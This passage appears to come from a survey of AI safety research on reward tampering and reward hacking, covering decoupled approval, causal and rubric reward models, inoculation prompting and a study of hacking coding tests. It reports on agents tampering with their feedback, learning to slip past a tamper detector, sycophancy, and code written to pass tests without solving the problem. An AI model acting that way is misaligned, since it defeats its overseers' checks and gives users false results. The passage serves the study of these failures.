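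| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning with feedback the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Most of the improvement came from switching from reward to myopic approval. Agents trained on ordinary approval didn't seek out the blocks, but they did tamper with those they came across on the way to an apple. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. Each result is an average over only two training runs.

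The detector, a network trained to recognise tampering, flagged every episode in which a standard agent it hadn't seen before tampered. But an agent trained against the detector learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The supervisor in decoupled approval doesn't try to recognise tampering, so the agent has no detector to get around.

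Independent draws were not quite enough for Q-learning. When the agent's current policy favours pressing the button, the agent both presses it and asks about pressing it more often. Over a whole training run, questions about pressing therefore tend to come up when ratings are inflated, although no single press affects which question is asked. The policy is a common cause of the questions and the inflated ratings, like whatever led the staff in the earlier example to press the button after inspecting an object. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making smaller updates for actions that the agent asks about often. In a small example with random starting values, 98 of 100 runs strongly favoured the right action with the correction, compared with 15 without it and none with ordinary approval.

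The supervisor in these experiments was a network that had learned from the true rewards, so it was far more dependable than a person would be. If a supervisor would approve a plastic strawberry, decoupling doesn't correct that mistake, because it is part of the honest approval δ. People may also find it harder to rate actions that nobody carries out. The proof concerns updates during training, so it doesn't show how a network will generalise to opportunities for tampering that were unavailable during training.

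### Scores that ignore length and flattery

A *causal reward model* is meant to correct some of the mistakes in the ratings. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) start from a causal graph in which both the true reward of an answer and a *spurious factor* Z, such as the answer's length, influence a person's preference label. They want a reward model whose score would stay the same if Z alone changed.

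To train for this directly, they would need pairs of answers that differ only in Z, and it is hard to turn a response of length 100 into an otherwise identical one of length 50. They settle for a weaker condition, which is that scores should be statistically independent of Z. The training loss becomes

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) + λ × (differences between the score distributions at different values of Z).

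The first part is the usual loss for learning from comparisons, where r is the score and σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. The second part sorts answers into groups, for example by length, and penalises the model if the scores in one group are distributed differently from those in another. The designers choose λ, the strength of the penalty.

To test whether the penalty reduces flattery, Wang and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the better answer in 80% of their training pairs and to the worse answer in the other 20%. They then used the resulting reward model to train a language model and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses were sycophantic for 92.67% of the prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.64%. A *conditional* version, which compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers and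 rejected answers only with other rejected answers, reduced it to 19.78%.

The gap between the two versions is probably due to how the data was designed. The phrase usually accompanied the better answer, so even a reward model that judged quality perfectly would have given higher average scores to answers with the phrase. The plain penalty penalizes this difference even though it is accurate. The conditional version doesn't, because among the preferred answers the phrase is unrelated to quality.

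But the plain penalty sometimes works better than the conditional one. In a test on film reviews, every positive review in the training data mentioned a particular topic, such as music, and the model had to judge whether new reviews were positive. Both penalties made it rely less on the topic, but the plain one raised average accuracy from about 74% to about 88%, while the conditional one lowered it to about 59%. On a test of discrimination by race, gender and age, where lower scores are better, the plain penalty scored 0.058, the conditional one 0.084 and an ordinary reward model 0.121.

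Designers have to name Z before they can penalise it. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid having to name Z with a method called Crome. They ask a large language model, the *oracle*, to name the attributes that make an answer good, such as factuality and relevance. A language model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute while changing as little else as possible, and they train the reward model to score the better version of each pair higher.

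Crome also needs to teach the reward model what to ignore, which it does by attaching two answers to an unrelated question. Suppose one explanation of vaccines is longer and more polished than another. Both are useless as replies to a question about the capital of Peru, so the reward model learns to score them as a tie despite their differences, without anyone having to list length or polish as a problem.

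Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4% on RewardBench, a set of comparisons that tests whether reward models pick the better answer. Accuracy improved by up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. Crome also helped in *best-of-N* selection, where a system generates N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N makes it more likely that some answer will score well because of a rare flaw in the reward model, and Crome's advantage held as N grew.

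### What happened to these methods in 2026

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) sorts this research into methods that weaken the influence of spurious attributes and methods, such as Crome, that strengthen the influence of intended ones. Some of the newer results on single biases look strong. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a reward model splits its internal representation into causal and non-causal parts. On mathematical reasoning, its average score hardly changed with the length of the answer, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across length groups. (A model that gave every answer the same score would do even better on this measure, so it has to be read alongside accuracy.)

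Flattery has been harder to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions they answered correctly when the user suggested no answer. All five favoured a wrong answer significantly more when the user proposed it, though the four recent models did much better than the older one. According to the paper, the signal for agreeing with the user overlaps with the reward signal inside the network, so it is hard to subtract the first without damaging the second.

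A written statement of the target doesn't guarantee better labels either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma compared answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those comparisons still gave sycophancy a positive weight. This reward model was a *rubric*, a weighted list of named behaviours. Because sycophancy was on the list, the error was visible and easy to correct by changing that weight or forbidding positive weights for undesirable behaviour. *BiasReducer* (2026) similarly notes that existing methods for editing a finished reward model apply a fixed correction to a bias specified in advance.

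Removing a listed bias can also push a model towards one that isn't listed. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model while subtracting points for length. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

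Suppose a reward model gives 3 points for each unit of effort a writer puts into length, 2 for confidence and 1 for accuracy. The writer puts all their effort into length. If designers remove the reward for length, the writer shifts all their effort to confidence, and accuracy does not improve.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that the usual tests, which score a fixed collection of answers, can give the same results for a correction that removes a bias as for one that moves the bias elsewhere or does other harm. Knowing the true reward of every answer in the collection doesn't help, because the trained model will write different answers. Testers need to look at what a model writes after training against the corrected reward, and to measure features besides the one they corrected. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods, and none was reported with the evidence needed to certify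 success.

Wang and colleagues design their causal reward model using a graph with separate variables for the target and the label, but the network they train has no variable for the labeller's mistakes that it could use to explain a bad label. The network is still trained to fit the labels, with a penalty for relying on one listed accompanying feature. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues say that by "true" causes they mean the user's belief about what is true, so a falsehood that the user believes would remain part of the target.

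Crome doesn't need a list of accompaniments, which is an advance, but it relies instead on the oracle's judgement of what makes an answer good. If the oracle treats a false claim as true, it may insert that claim to "improve" an answer's factuality, and the reward model will learn to prefer answers that contain it. None of these corrections would remove an error that the oracle and the human labellers share.

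### Giving a flawed label another explanation

*Inoculation prompting* keeps the flawed labels but changes the context in which the model sees them. One experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model on insecure code, which can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model starts to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. The experimenters put an instruction before each training example, telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. After training they removed the instruction, and the model no longer showed emergent misalignment with an ordinary prompt or with none.

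The instruction provides another explanation for the bad example. Suppose a well-meaning assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time without being asked to, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. Insecure code then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If both are told to act maliciously, the well-meaning assistant might comply 90% of the time and the malicious one 99%, so the same code multiplies the odds by only 1.1. Training doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but it changes a network less when the network already gave the example a high probability. The instruction makes the insecure code more probable, so training should change the model's default behavior less.

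But the model does learn the unwanted behaviour. A prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought it back, and prompts that merely mentioned writing code did so to some degree, including one that said the model writes *secure* code. Inoculation therefore ties the behaviour only loosely to a cue. Designers also have to know what is wrong with their labels, because the prompt must describe the flaw. They could describe a known loophole in a coding test, but not a fake that none of them has recognised.

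A model can learn to game its proxies even when every label is right. The 2025 post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes a model that learned to hack coding tasks from examples that contained no hacks. Hacking here means writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The experimenters gave the model coding problems that each had one wrong test, along with a prompt that encouraged it to hack. They threw out the solutions that hacked and trained the model on the remaining 146 without the prompt. After this training, the model hacked more often than before.

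The cause was probably the reasoning before each answer. The model mentioned a test in 50% of these reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20%. The labels were based only on the final solution, but training also strengthened the reasoning that led to it, as Turner's account of reward would predict. One reader suggested that the model was already likely to write honest final answers, so training on them changed little, whereas the test-focused reasoning was new to it.

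Some hacks may have slipped through the filter, although the experimenters checked many of the solutions by hand as well as with a language model, and removed two or three hacks that the language model had missed. The dataset is also small, and designers wouldn't normally generate training data with a prompt that encourages hacking. But ordinary reinforcement learning might produce similar reasoning without such a prompt, and a grader that checks only the final code would reward that reasoning whenever the code was right.

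Inoculation keeps the bad instruction in the prompt during training, and the model behaves well when the instruction is later absent. The hacking experiment did nearly the opposite. It left the instruction that had shaped the reasoning out of the training prompts, and the model learned to reason that way without being told to. What a model learns from an example therefore depends on whether something in the prompt could explain the behavior, and labeling the final answer correctly doesn't control that.

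### Which learners could reach their labels?

Comparisons between such methods are becoming stricter. *Steering RL Training*, for example, trains models in an environment with a loophole and compares them with a model trained without the loophole, so an intervention has to do more than outperform no intervention. But for tampering, it also matters whether the learner could interfere with the label channel. Among the main experiments behind the methods in this table, only REALab's allowed this.

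| Method | What it assumes about the label channel | Tested on a learner able to influence the channel? |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The designer wrote a reward function that works well in a known training environment, and finished before the agent acted | No, the reward function was fixed |
| Decoupled approval | The supervisor judges accurately, and tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount | Yes, in REALab, with a simulated supervisor |
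| Invariance penalty (Wang and colleagues) | Designers can name and measure whatever biases the labels | No, the trained model could exploit the scores but couldn't change the labels |
| Altered pairs of answers (Crome) | A language model can correctly name what makes an answer good and rewrite answers accordingly | No, best-of-N selection searched for high scores but left the labels alone |
| Inoculation prompting | Designers know how the labels are flawed and can describe the flaw in a prompt | No, the insecure code was fixed in advance |
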